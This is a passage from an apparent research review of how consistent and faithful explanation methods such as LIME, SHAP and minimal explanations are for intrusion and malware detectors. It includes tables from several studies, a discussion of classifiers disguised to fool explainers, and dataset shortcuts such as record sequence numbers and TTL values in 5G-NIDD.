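They compared this version with standard LIME on four intrusion datasets and three model types: a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost. To measure repeatability, they explained the same record several times and calculated the Jaccard overlap of the top features. To test faithfulness by feature removal, they replaced top-ranked features with average values and calculated the correlation between the features' scores and the fall in the model's output. A negative coefficient means that features with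 higher scores tended to affect the output less.

Each cell below gives the result for standard LIME, followed by the result for the rule-valid version.

| Dataset | Repeatability: neural network | Random forest | XGBoost | Faithfulness: neural network | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 0.17 → 0.52 | 0.23 → 0.74 | 0.15 → 0.62 | −0.05 → 0.20 | 0.18 → 0.66 | 0.14 → 0.38 |
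| CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.37 → 0.45 | 0.52 → 0.67 | 0.44 → 0.50 | 0.50 → −0.05 | 0.31 → 0.39 | 0.21 → 0.29 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 1.00 → 0.48 | 1.00 → 0.69 | 1.00 → 0.43 | 0.19 → −0.14 | 0.66 → 0.56 | 0.25 → 0.10 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 1.00 → 0.39 | 1.00 → 0.86 | 1.00 → 0.60 | 0.49 → −0.30 | 0.36 → 0.36 | 0.31 → −0.07 |

Standard LIME's explanations were perfectly repeatable in six of the twelve comparisons. These six covered all three model types but only two datasets, so the perfect scores probably came from the data or the settings, not the models. In the six comparisons on the other two datasets, standard LIME's repeatability averaged 0.31. The rule-valid version was about equally repeatable on both pairs of datasets, averaging 0.575 on the first and 0.58 on the second.

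A score of exactly 1.00 is odd for a method based on random samples. A fixed seed would explain it, but so would a few features ranking far above the rest. El-Mahmoud and colleagues do not report the seeds, the number of repeats or the number of top features. They also changed the sampling and added the repair at the same time, so the comparison measures only the combined effect.

The faithfulness coefficient changed sign in five of the twelve comparisons, including all four for the neural network. Four of the five changes were from positive to negative. The choice of artificial inputs can therefore reverse an explanation's result on this test. This doesn't prove that the rule-valid explanations are worse, because the test replaces features with averages, which can itself create impossible traffic. The test may give an explanation a lower score because it describes how the model treats possible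 traffic.

The table also shows that repeatability is a poor guide to faithfulness. In the six cases where standard LIME repeated perfectly, its faithfulness ranged from 0.19 to 0.66. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT (which compares a network's activations for an input with those for a reference input) all repeated perfectly because their calculations were deterministic. Their average faithfulness still ranged from 0.43 to 0.80, depending on the model and settings.

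Shared settings may also have increased the agreement between methods. The adapted versions of DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients explained the same neural network and used the same rule to choose a reference input. The correlation between their feature rankings was above 0.91 on three of the four datasets, while the average over all pairs of configurations was about 0.3 or less. The shared reference rule is only part of the reason, since the two methods are mathematically related and would agree to some extent anyway.

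When the inputs followed the rules, some methods became more stable and others less stable. The researchers attacked the neural network by altering its inputs, repaired the altered inputs and compared the explanations before and after. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the average similarity rose from 0.21 to 0.41 for Integrated Gradients and from −0.02 to 0.45 for DeepLIFT. It fell from 0.15 to 0.13 for LIME and from 0.22 to 0.12 for SHAP.

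### From repeatability to within-class consistency

The audit measured repeatability and did not compare different alerts from one attack class. But repeatability does limit within-class consistency. Suppose a method always returns $k$ features, and feature $j$ appears in the explanation of alert $x$ with probability $p_j$ and in that of alert $y$ with probability $q_j$. With independent runs, the expected Dice score between the two alerts is $\frac{1}{k}\sum_j p_j q_j$, and between two runs on $x$ it is $\frac{1}{k}\sum_j p_j^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

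$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_j p_j q_j \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_j p_j^2 \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_j q_j^2}.$$

The average similarity between alerts therefore cannot exceed the average similarity between repeated runs on the same alert. For the neural network on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, rule-valid LIME had a Jaccard overlap of 0.39 between runs, which corresponds to a mean Dice score of at most 0.56, so within-class consistency for comparable alerts could not exceed 0.56. A higher figure would suggest that the runs were not independent, perhaps because all the alerts were explained with the same random seed.

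There is no corresponding lower limit, because each alert could have a perfectly repeatable explanation that shares no features with any other alert's. The fall from 1.0 to 0.575 therefore reduces the upper limit on within-class consistency but doesn't show how similar the explanations in any class were.

The problem of impossible inputs does apply here, and it may raise within-class consistency. LIME creates similar impossible flows around every SYN flood. If the model reacts to all of them in the same arbitrary way, the features that cause that reaction will appear in every explanation. A researcher who reports high within-class consistency for LIME should therefore repeat the calculation with a different rule for altering the inputs.

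### Consistency as evidence in UNAD+

In *UNAD+*, Alzubi and Stahl (2026) use consistency to support their choice of LIME as an explanation tool. UNAD+ detects unknown attacks with 100 anomaly detectors trained on harmless traffic and a random forest that corrects their errors. LIME explains the forest's predictions. On CICIDS2017, LIME repeatedly listed features such as the variance in packet length for correctly detected attacks, including password guessing (SSH-Patator) and a slow denial-of-service attack. Alzubi and Stahl take this recurrence as evidence that the forest relies on meaningful signs of an attack rather than spurious correlations. They also describe the explanations as broadly consistent when they inspected cases repeatedly or changed inputs slightly, and write that this "suggests that LIME is suitable as an analyst-facing explanation tool".

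The features they mention are plausible, but a method that returned the same features for every alert would also pass this inspection. They give no figure for stability. El-Mahmoud and colleagues measured the repeatability of standard LIME on random forests trained on the same two datasets, and got 0.52 for CICIDS2017 and 0.23 for NSL-KDD. Their forests and preprocessing differed from those of UNAD+, so the figures may not apply to it, but they are a good reason to measure the stability of its explanations.

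UNAD+ reports over 99% agreement between the forest and a simple decision tree trained to imitate it. This supports the tree as an approximate description of the forest, but it does not test LIME's explanations. An easy first check would be whether the features LIME selects for a flow also appear on the flow's path through the tree.

To support the claim about LIME, the paper would need:

- occurrence rates for each attack class, with the number of alerts and of features per explanation;
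- repeatability with separate random seeds, for both standard and rule-valid inputs;
- the same figures for a forest trained on shuffled labels;
- a direct test of whether the forest's predictions depend on the features that LIME lists.

Ruling out spurious correlations would take further evidence about the attacks and the datasets, because the forest could really depend on a shortcut.

### Classifiers that disguise their reasons

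The unfaithful explanations so far were accidental, but a developer can also produce them on purpose. LIME and SHAP explain a classifier using its outputs on artificial inputs, which often look different from real data. A developer can therefore build a classifier that behaves differently on real data and on artificial inputs.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, demonstrated this with classifiers that used only race or gender to classify real data. Their three datasets covered criminal defendants, crime in US communities and loan applicants in Germany. Once these classifiers were disguised, LIME ranked a harmless feature first for 100% of the held-out records in two datasets and 91% in the third. The disguised classifiers still gave the same answers as the originals on all these records. In two datasets, therefore, LIME's top feature was perfectly consistent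 but had no influence on the real decisions.

The result for SHAP is less clear-cut. The feature that the original classifier used was no longer ranked first in 84% to 100% of records, but the disguised classifiers agreed with the originals on only 75% to 91% of records. The 100% and the 75% came from the same dataset, so the harmless feature may really have affected some decisions there. When Slack and colleagues used two harmless features, which they tried on two datasets, the original feature lost its first-place ranking in only 67% and 71% of records.

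They did not test security products, but the same risk exists wherever a buyer can query a detector but not inspect how it works. A supplier could sell a detector that only checks addresses against a list, while LIME attributes every alert to packet timing. High within-class consistency would then make the false explanation more convincing.

One defence is to use only artificial inputs that obey the rules for valid traffic. El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that an explanation method restricted in this way returns the same explanation for any two models that respond identically to every rule-valid input. A disguise that reacts only to impossible traffic would then have no effect. But traffic can obey all the rules and still look artificial, and El-Mahmoud's team did not test any attacks aimed at explanations. Their SHAP method for tree models also doesn't repair its artificial inputs, so the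 guarantee may not apply to it.

Another approach is to make the inputs more realistic. ALIME, for example, generates altered copies with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce typical data. Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene describe its explanations as more stable and more faithful than those of standard LIME, but that comparison used ordinary classifiers. *SHLIME* (2025) is a more direct attempt to stop attacks that fool SHAP and LIME.

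### When low consistency is faithful

A faithful method can also score badly on consistency, because the model may use different features for different variants of an attack. Suppose a detector flags any app that has both features a and b, or both features c and d. In a family of ten apps, five have only a and b, and the other five have only c and d. The only minimal explanation is {a, b} for the first five and {c, d} for the rest. Of the 45 pairs of apps, 20 have identical explanations and 25 have explanations with nothing in common, so the mean Dice score is 0.44. A method that returned {a, b} for all ten apps would be wrong about half of them but score 1, so choosing between the methods by consistency would favor it over the faithful one.

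Fan and colleagues may have run into this problem with LORE, a method that explains a prediction with a rule from a small decision tree. Its rules for two apps in the FakeInst family shared no features, and one of them was nearly the same as its rule for an app from another family. They took this as evidence that LORE is fragile, reasoning that apps in one family behave alike. But both FakeInst rules could be correct if the classifier recognised the two apps by different features. Their reading is more likely, since LORE ranked fourth of five in their feature-removal test for family classification, but they did not check these two rules separately.

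The same study shows that such cases are hard to settle from consistency scores. For the same classifier and the same 448 test apps in the Plankton family, the mean similarity between explanations was 0.874 for LIME and 0.214 for SHAP. LIME may have missed real differences in how the classifier treated the apps, or SHAP may have exaggerated small ones.

Running the method on each alert with several seeds helps to narrow down why explanations differ between alerts. If each alert keeps its own explanation across seeds, sampling noise does not cause the differences. If the explanations also fall into groups that match known variants, such as apps built with different tools, the model is more likely to be using different features for each group. Confirming this still requires a test on the model.

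A consistency score determines only the row in the table below, and the column depends on separate evidence about the model. That evidence is strongest for minimal explanations, which are provably correct about the model, and weakest for LEMNA, which approximates the classifier with a mixture of linear models. LEMNA came last in Fan and colleagues' feature-removal tests, so the features it listed were probably not the main ones behind the predictions.

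| | Faithful | Not faithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistent** | Seq in 5G-NIDD: it is in every minimal explanation for seven of the eight attack classes, and changing it alone can reverse the verdict | LIME on a disguised classifier: it ranked a harmless feature first for every held-out record in two datasets |
| **Not consistent** | Minimal explanations in PFCP: each one guarantees the verdict, but two of them share at most about half their features on average | LEMNA on Android malware: the mean similarity within a family was only 0.179, and for the FakeDoc family it was no higher than the similarity to other families |

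## Testing a consistent explanation against the model

Within-class consistency is measured by comparing explanations only with one another. To test whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that the detector depends on the features listed in it, a researcher has to change those features and run the detector again. The few studies that measured both consistency and faithfulness suggest that noisy explanation methods do badly on both. Among methods without much noise, consistency predicts faithfulness poorly.

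### Removing the named features

Warnecke and colleagues call their version of this test descriptive accuracy. They remove the $k$ features that an explanation ranks highest, $x_1$ to $x_k$, and record the score that the network still gives to its original answer $c$:

$$\mathrm{DA}_k(x) = f(x \mid x_1 = 0, \dots, x_k = 0)_c.$$

They repeated this for larger and larger $k$ and calculated the area under the resulting curve. If an explanation ranks the important features first, the score falls quickly and the area is small. For apps and PDF files described by lists of features, removing a feature meant setting it to 0. For a detector that reads an app's raw instructions, it meant replacing an instruction with one that does nothing.

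Fan and colleagues use a yes-or-no version, which they call effectiveness. They reverse the values of the top $k$ features, so that a permission the app had becomes one it lacks, and check whether the predicted label changes. Effectiveness is the share of apps whose label changes. An app whose malware score falls from 0.99 to 0.55 therefore counts as a failure, just like an app whose score doesn't change.

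This test can penalise a method for reporting evidence on both sides. For one app that a classifier had flagged as malware, three of SHAP's top five features had negative scores, meaning they pushed the output towards "benign". If those scores were right, reversing the three features would make the app look more malicious and offset the effect of reversing the other two. Changing only the features that pushed towards the prediction would be fairer.

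### Testing a whole attack class

Both tests judge one explanation at a time. To test the features that recur across an attack class, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Split the alerts in the class into two halves, keeping all flows from one attack in the same half.
2. Calculate occurrence rates on the first half and select the features with a rate of at least 80%.
3. In each alert of the second half, replace the values of these features with those from a randomly chosen harmless flow.
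4. Run the detector and count how many alerts become "benign".
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times with equally many random features.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The second half contains 200 SYN floods, and the selected features are Seq, SynAck and sMeanPktSz. When the researcher replaces all three, 150 alerts become benign. The researcher then tries 1,000 random sets of three features from the 92 in the data. Replacing a random set makes 6 alerts benign on average, and only four of the sets do as well as the selected one. The detector clearly depends on something in the selected set.

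The comparison is a little too easy if the random sets include features that the detector never uses. If the sets were drawn only from, say, the 30 features that the detector uses, their average might rise to 18 alerts.

A large effect for the whole set also doesn't show that every feature in it matters. Suppose that replacing Seq alone changes the verdict to benign for 140 alerts, while replacing SynAck and sMeanPktSz together does so for only 3. Seq accounts for nearly all of the effect, and the other two hardly affect the verdict, even if their occurrence rates are 100%.

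A method could also pass the test by returning the typical features of the class for every alert, whatever the detector did in each case. To check for this, the researcher can compare alerts within the class. Suppose SynAck appears in the explanations of 160 of the 200 alerts. If replacing it lowers the detector's output by the same amount in those 160 as in the other 40, the explanations don't show which alerts depend on SynAck. Similarly, if sMeanPktSz is supposed to be specific to SYN floods, replacing it should have a larger effect on SYN floods than on UDP floods.

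### Both properties in Android malware

Fan and colleagues measured within-class consistency and effectiveness in the same study. They used random forests of 100 trees for both tasks, malware detection and family identification, on datasets of 1,260 to 9,133 malicious apps.

They compared LIME, SHAP, LEMNA, LORE and Anchor. Anchor looks for an if-then rule such that nearly all altered copies of the app that satisfy the rule get the same prediction. Their consistency score, "robustness", is the similarity within families minus the similarity between families. The table gives the results for the dataset with 36 families, using the top five features, and each method's overall rank in the effectiveness test.

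| Method | Similarity within families | Similarity between families | Difference | Effectiveness rank: family identification | Effectiveness rank: malware detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.840 | 0.229 | 0.611 | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP | 0.452 | 0.099 | 0.354 | 2 | 4 |
| Anchor | 0.340 | 0.069 | 0.271 | 3 | 3 |
| LORE | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.154 | 4 | 2 |
| LEMNA | 0.179 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 5 | 5 |

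In family identification, the ranking by consistency matches the ranking by effectiveness exactly. If the two were unrelated, this would happen once in 120 times. In malware detection, LORE rises to second place in effectiveness and SHAP falls to fourth, close behind Anchor. The rank correlation between effectiveness and consistency, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, falls to 0.6. Without LIME, it is only 0.2. The malware detection result is a weak counterexample because Fan and colleagues measured consistency only in family identification. LORE's rules may have been more consistent when the forest had only two labels.

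Noise could explain the match in family identification. A method that picks features partly at random will give different explanations for similar apps and will also miss features that matter. This fits the ranking by retraining stability, which was nearly the same as the other two, with LIME and SHAP at the top and LEMNA at the bottom. All five methods query the model, so the study doesn't test a method that is consistent because it ignores the model.

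The effectiveness test also resembles LIME's own procedure, since both alter features and check how the output changes. This gives LIME an advantage over SHAP, whose averages also cover inputs very different from the app. But the advantage doesn't guarantee that LIME will score best. In the study by Warnecke and colleagues, LIME made its altered copies by setting features to 0, exactly as the removal test did for two of their systems, and Integrated Gradients still beat it on both.

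In family identification, the test with $k = 5$ also usually changed fewer features for LORE than for LIME, because LORE's rules averaged only 3.2 to 4.1 features, depending on the dataset. Fan and colleagues did not run the test with random features. With dozens of possible families, changing any five features may sometimes be enough to make the model assign an app to a different one.

Even LIME's lead in consistency depends partly on the large families, which dominate the averages. LIME averages 0.611 and SHAP 0.354, but if every family counts equally, the averages are 0.59 and 0.46. SHAP scored higher than LIME in 11 of the 36 families, and each of those 11 had at most 74 test apps.

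These family scores could have supported a much better test of the link between consistency and faithfulness. LIME's explanations had a mean similarity of 0.977 in the Utchi family and only 0.532 in SmsKey. If consistency indicates faithfulness, changing LIME's top features should alter the prediction more often in Utchi than in SmsKey, and a similar pattern should hold across all 36 families. An analyst could then judge whether to trust a given method more in families where its explanations agree. The study reports effectiveness only for whole datasets, so its results can't be used for this test.

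One of its inferences about individual features is also doubtful. In the smallest dataset, changing LIME's top five features reversed the malware verdict for 71% of apps. The call that reads the phone's subscriber number was also among the features changed in 71% of apps, and Fan and colleagues conclude that changing it was necessary. But they changed the features in order of rank and counted every feature they changed until the verdict flipped. A feature that always ranked first would be counted in every success, even if it contributed nothing. They could have tested necessity by restoring the call in each successful case and checking whether the malware verdict returned.

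The researchers repeated the study with three other kinds of classifier and got nearly the same ordering of methods. This makes it less likely that the match is peculiar to random forests, but the repeats added no new methods or apps. The study is modest evidence that more consistent methods also tend to be more faithful when the methods differ greatly in noise.

### Stability and faithfulness in other security systems

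Intrusion detection studies have more often measured faithfulness alongside repeatability or stability under small input changes than alongside within-class consistency. They can't directly test whether explanations that are consistent within a class are also faithful, but they show whether stable explanations tend to be faithful.

Kalakoti and colleagues explained a neural network that sorts the alerts of an existing intrusion detection system into important and irrelevant ones. They tested four explanation methods on 2,000 alerts. They measured stability as the largest change in an explanation among nearby inputs with the same prediction, and faithfulness with two measures, faithfulness correlation and monotonicity. Faithfulness correlation replaces random groups of features with baseline values and compares the sum of those features' scores with the change in the model's output. Monotonicity,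 as they describe it, adds features in order of importance and tracks the effect on the predicted probability.

| Method | Largest change in explanation (lower is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Monotonicity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.0008 | 0.756 | 78.4% |
| SHAP | 0.0245 | 0.396 | 64.5% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.1774 | 0.176 | 73.7% |
| LIME | 0.3617 | 0.421 | 59.6% |

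DeepLIFT was the most stable and the most faithful on both measures. Among the other three methods, there was no clear relationship between stability and faithfulness. LIME was by far the least stable but came second on faithfulness correlation, ahead of SHAP, whose explanations changed about fifteen times less. Stability as the paper defines it also depends on the size of the scores, so a method whose scores were all ten times smaller would look ten times more stable.

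Munilla and Khammas (2026), in *Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared SHAP and LIME on traffic from internet-connected devices, using three datasets and four kinds of classifier. They altered each input with DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that flips the prediction. They found a trade-off: LIME kept more of its top ten features after the attack, but SHAP did better on a measure they call completeness, which checks whether DeepFool changed at least one of the explanation's highest-ranked features.

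Both measures have serious weaknesses. One of the datasets has only 19 features, so if DeepFool changes ten of them, any list of ten features must include at least one that changed. A random list would then get a perfect score. The stability measure is odd because the attack changes the prediction, and a faithful explanation should often change with it. LIME's greater stability may therefore be a fault.

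The study by Warnecke and colleagues gives clearer evidence, although it dates from 2019. They averaged results over two Android malware detectors, a detector of malicious PDF files and a detector of vulnerable source code.

| Method | Overlap between repeated runs (higher is better) | Area under the removal curve (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 0.431 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 1.000 | 0.454 |
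| Gradients | 1.000 | 0.600 |
| LIME | 0.353 | 0.582 |
| LEMNA | 0.289 | 0.702 |
| SHAP | 0.279 | 0.823 |

The last three methods rely on random samples, and among them the more repeatable methods were also more faithful, which is the pattern noise would produce. The first three calculate their scores from the network's internals without randomness, so they all repeat perfectly. Their faithfulness still differs a lot, and plain gradients were slightly less faithful than LIME. The protocol-aware audit by El-Mahmoud and colleagues also found a wide range of faithfulness among explanations that repeated perfectly.

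SHAP did worse than LEMNA here but better in the study by Fan and colleagues. The two studies' results differ even on Android malware described by lists of features, so a method that does well on one detector still needs the test on another.

Warnecke and colleagues also provide one case where within-class consistency and faithfulness clearly coincide. On the detector that reads raw Android instructions, only Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation gave identical explanations within each malware family. They were also the only methods whose top-ranked instructions substantially affected the network's output. Their areas under the removal curve were 0.499 and 0.504, compared with 0.858 to 0.983 for the other four methods.

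### Impossible inputs and stand-ins

Removal tests can create impossible inputs, as LIME does. An Android app can't send text messages without permission, but a removal test may delete the permission and keep the call that sends the message. If the verdict changes, the cause may be the impossible combination rather than the loss of the permission. Comparing the result with that of removing random features helps only partly, because removing some features produces stranger inputs than removing others. Taking all the replacement values from one harmless flow, as in the class-level test above, keeps them compatible with each other, but they may still be incompatible with the values that weren't replaced.

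A second problem is that one feature can substitute for another. Suppose half the trees in a random forest use a flow's packet rate and the other half use its closely related bit rate. Changing the packet rate alone may not change the verdict, because the other trees still classify the flow as an attack. An explanation that named only the packet rate would then fail the test, even though the forest uses that feature. Changing related features together solves this, but then the test can't separate their effects.

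Some researchers retrain the model without the feature, which tests only whether the other features can replace it. Tolay examined an XGBoost detector whose built-in importance measure was heavily concentrated on one feature, called Number. Number's median was 10 in harmless traffic and 100 in attacks. When Tolay removed Number and retrained the detector, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.985597 to 0.985574. The remaining 38 features therefore contained enough information to replace Number. But the original model may still have depended on Number for most of its verdicts. To find out, one would have to change Number and run the original model without retraining.

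### When faithfulness tests disagree

A provably correct explanation can fail a removal test. Suppose a detector raises an alert if "(a and b) or (c and d)" is true, and receives an input in which all four features are true. The set {a, b} is a minimal explanation, because a and b together guarantee the alert whatever the other values are, and neither does so alone. But setting both to false doesn't stop the alert, since c and d still trigger it, so the explanation's effectiveness would be 0.

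| Features named | Setting them to false cancels the alert | Keeping them true guarantees the alert | Includes a feature the detector ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | No | Yes | No |
| a, c | Yes | No | No |
| a, c, e | Yes | No | Yes |
| a, b, c | Yes | Yes | No |

The list {a, c, e} passes the removal test even though the detector ignores e. A method that listed these three features for every such alert would have perfect consistency and 100% effectiveness, but it would still be wrong to include e.

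The difference affects the results of Fan and colleagues, whose effectiveness test checks the claim in the second column. An Anchor rule is supposed to make the prediction very likely whatever the other features are, which is closer to the guarantee in the third column. The test therefore evaluates Anchor on something its rules aren't meant to guarantee.

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that the best explanation of a prediction can be different under each of three common criteria. Infidelity measures how badly the feature scores predict changes in the model's output. Sufficiency is the output lost when only the top features remain, and comprehensiveness is the output lost when those features are removed. The removal tests of Warnecke and Fan fall under comprehensiveness.

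Their example is a model with four yes-or-no features that outputs 20 when all four are present. Removing only the first feature lowers the output by 12, only the second by 3, only the third by 2, and only the fourth by 1. When only two features remain, the output is 1 for the first and second, 7 for the second and third, 6 for the third and fourth, and 5 for the first and fourth. The table compares three explanations, using the top two features of each for the last two criteria.

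| Scores for the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first explanation perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but it ranks last on the other two criteria. Every value in this example is exact, so better measurement wouldn't resolve the disagreement. The model is also well behaved, in that adding a feature never lowers its output.

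Real detectors can produce similar conflicts. In the results of Kalakoti and colleagues, LIME ranked second of four methods on faithfulness correlation and last on monotonicity, while Integrated Gradients ranked last on faithfulness correlation and second on monotonicity. Which of these two methods appears more faithful therefore depends on the measure used.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies which claim about the model the explanation is meant to express. On this view, it would be a mistake to look for a single correct measure of faithfulness.

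The right test for an explained alert depends on how the analyst will read the list of features. If the analyst takes the list to mean that the verdict depends on these features, a removal test is appropriate. If the analyst takes it to mean that these features are enough for the verdict, the test should keep them fixed and change all the others.

### Detectors with known rules

A stricter check is to explain a detector whose decision rule is known. A researcher could write the rule by hand, for example one that flags a flow if Seq is above one threshold and sTtl is below another, and run the explanation methods on real flows. The rule uses only those two features, so any other feature in an explanation is an error under every definition of faithfulness. If LIME listed Seq, sTtl and Dur for every alert, its explanations would be perfectly consistent within the class, but all of them would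 be wrong to include Dur.

The classifiers that Slack and colleagues disguised were a test of this kind, since the researchers knew which feature decided the real cases. Munilla and Khammas ran a less strict test, in which they added an unrelated feature to the data before training and checked whether it appeared among the top features. LIME assigned more importance to such features than SHAP did. But a trained model can learn accidental patterns in an unrelated feature, so an explanation that includes the feature isn't necessarily wrong about the model.

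Synthetic data have the same limitation. In *I Choose You*, Dietz, Schleicher and colleagues (2025) generated datasets with at least five informative features and added copies or combinations of existing features, or pure noise. A forest trained on such data may use a copy instead of the original, so the list of informative features does not reliably show which features the model uses. The researchers measured only whether LIME and SHAP agreed. When they added more informative features and then kept ten features at random for training, the two methods agreed best on the order of the top features, although the forest's accuracy fell sharply. They suspect that the random choice often left one strong feature among weak ones, which made it easy for both methods to rank the same feature first.

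The main weakness of hand-written rules is their simplicity. A method that correctly explains a rule with two thresholds may still fail on an XGBoost model with 100 trees. A known-rule test is therefore more useful for identifying bad methods than for confirming that a method works.

### Provable checks on the real detector

For tree models, the checker in VoTE-XAI makes it possible to test explanations from any method on the detector itself. Given SHAP's top five features for an alert, it can answer two questions:

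- If these five can take any values and the others stay fixed, can the verdict change?
- If these five stay fixed and the others can take any values, must the verdict stay the same?

If the answer to the first question is no, the explanation would have failed a removal test whatever replacement values were used. An ordinary test can't establish this because it tries only a few values. If the answer to the second question is yes, the five features guarantee the verdict, though some may be unnecessary.

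A researcher could report the share of alerts that pass each check alongside the within-class consistency of the same explanations. The running time should be manageable. VoTE-XAI needs 0.002 seconds to compute a whole minimal explanation on MSA. If two checks on a 5G-NIDD alert took no longer than that, checking all 147,306 detected attacks would take at most about five minutes.

The proofs also cover impossible inputs, so a researcher who finds that the verdict can change should then try values from recorded flows. If the verdict still changes, and changes much more often when these values replace the named features than when they replace randomly chosen ones, that is good evidence that the detector depends on at least some of the named features.

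## Faithful to the model but wrong about the attack

Researchers usually record attacks in a laboratory over a few days, using a handful of machines. All attacks of one class may come from the same device, in the same hour and through the same number of routers. If the harmless traffic differs in any of these respects, a classifier can use the difference to recognise the attacks. A feature that predicts the label because of how the researchers collected the data is a shortcut. A faithful explanation will include the shortcut for every alert that depends on it.

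Shortcuts tend to produce higher consistency than real signs of an attack, because laboratory set-ups vary less than attacks do. Suppose 90% of password-guessing flows and 5% of harmless flows contain many short packets, while every attack flow has an sTtl of 63 and every harmless flow has 64. A decision tree that splits on sTtl alone separates the two groups perfectly. Every minimal explanation is then {sTtl}, so within-class consistency is 1. Without sTtl, the tree would have to combine several imperfect signs, and its explanations would probably differ from one attack to the next.

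Researchers have found such features in practice. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani cite Drichel and Meyer, who used explanations to find biases in classifiers that detect botnets by their machine-generated domain names. Performance fell once they removed the biases. Martins and colleagues dropped the minimum and maximum time-to-live from two flow datasets because these features predicted attacks unrealistically well in one of them. They also found that the ID number of a DNS query was the second most relevant feature for infiltration attacks in another dataset. The number only identifies a query, but it was zero for almost all flows in every other attack class. They recommend removing it before training.

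### What Seq, Offset and sTtl record

The most consistent features in the 5G study may be shortcuts too. The column names in 5G-NIDD match those of Argus, a program that turns captured packets into flow records. Debian's *RA(1)*, the manual page for the program that reads these records, defines "seq" as the Argus sequence number and "offset" as the record's byte position in a file or stream. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani instead describe Offset as the fragmentation offset in the packet header. They also list "rate" as bits per second and identical to Load, whereas the manual gives it in packets per second. They had to work out some of the meanings themselves, so the manual is probably more reliable.

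In *Attribute clarification* (2019), a message to the Argus mailing list, Argus's creator Carter Bullard explained that the sequence number goes up by one with each record and helps users notice missing data. He thought the distance between two records might contain some information but depended mostly on things of little interest, such as the traffic mix and the program's configuration. The user who had asked about the number concluded that it would bias a traffic model and should be left out.

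Record numbers can still predict attacks within one dataset. IEEE DataPort lists an archive named "BS1_each_attack_argus", which suggests that the dataset's creators made separate Argus files for each attack. Suppose one file starts with 3,000 harmless flows, and a flood then fills records 3,001 to 200,000. A classifier can find the flood by checking whether Seq is above 3,000. Splitting the flows 80:20 into training and test sets, as in the 5G study, would not expose the problem, because both sets would contain flows from the same file. On another network, the classifier might miss a flood at record 500 and flag a website visit at record 150,000.

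The minimal explanations make this possibility more serious, because changing Seq alone can reverse the verdict for every alert explained in seven of the eight attack classes. If Seq is the Argus number, the same traffic could go from "malicious" to "benign" just because its record was numbered differently. Argus may never assign the number required, so this needs a test with realistic values. A researcher could give each attack flow the Seq and Offset of a randomly chosen harmless flow and rerun the original detector. No attack depends on how its records are numbered, so every changed verdict would be evidence of a shortcut.

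Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani did not run such a test. In *An empirical assessment of ML models for 5G network intrusion detection*, Bouke and Abdullah (2024) compared thirteen models on 5G-NIDD with a procedure designed to avoid data leakage. Data leakage usually means that information from the test set has reached training, for example because someone selected features before splitting the data. Preventing this would not stop a model from using record numbers.

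The feature sTtl may reflect the equipment used in the experiment rather than the attack. *5G-NIDD* (Samarakoon, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks launched from Raspberry Pi computers, which reached the 5G network over Wi-Fi through a Huawei modem. The harmless traffic came from Motorola phones with their own 5G connections. Linux and Android normally start packets with a time-to-live of 64, and a modem that acts as a router lowers it by one. The attack packets may therefore have arrived with 63 and the phones' packets with 64. Some attack tools set the value themselves, in which case sTtl could identify the tool. Either way, attack traffic from a different device or tool could have the same sTtl as ordinary users' traffic.

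The time-to-live of the replies, dTtl, has a similar problem. All the attacks targeted one server at the edge of the 5G network, while much of the harmless traffic went to streaming services and websites, so dTtl may only identify the server. Similarly, dTtl and dHops may have been missing from the explanations of false alarms because those flows went to other destinations. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani suggest instead that the flows lacked the structure of a real attack.

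These are inferences from the documentation and the equipment, and confirming them requires checking the values in the dataset. They are still strong enough that the high rates of Seq, Offset and sTtl should not count as evidence that the detector has learned how the attacks work.

### Why a ping indicator appears in HTTP floods

ECO, a ping indicator, appears in over 90% of the minimal explanations for HTTP floods and slow-rate attacks but in few of those for ICMP floods. This looks backwards, because pings belong to the ICMP protocol.

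This happens because an occurrence rate does not include the feature's value. Argus gives the state ECO only to ICMP flows, and an HTTP flood uses TCP, so ECO must be 0 in every HTTP flood. The minimal explanations for HTTP floods therefore contain "ECO = 0", which means that the flow is not a ping. The model probably needs this condition because some harmless flows in its training data were pings. An ICMP flood made up of ping requests has ECO = 1, but its other features usually guarantee the verdict on their own.

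A detector would reproduce this pattern if it flagged every flow that "has many packets and is not a ping" or "has an extreme packet rate". An HTTP flood with many packets and a moderate packet rate would have only one minimal explanation, which includes ECO. An ICMP flood with an extreme packet rate would also have only one, which contains the packet rate alone. ECO would therefore appear in 100% of the explanations for the HTTP flood, which contains no pings, and in 0% of those for the ICMP flood, which consists of pings.

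Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani call dTtl and ECO "critical indicators of slow-rate attacks". This is fair for ECO if it means the detector's output depends on the feature. But an analyst who reads "ECO (ping request)" in an alert may start looking for pings, and "ECO = 0" is true of all TCP and UDP traffic, harmless or not. Martins and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the absence of DNS activity helps rule out attack classes.

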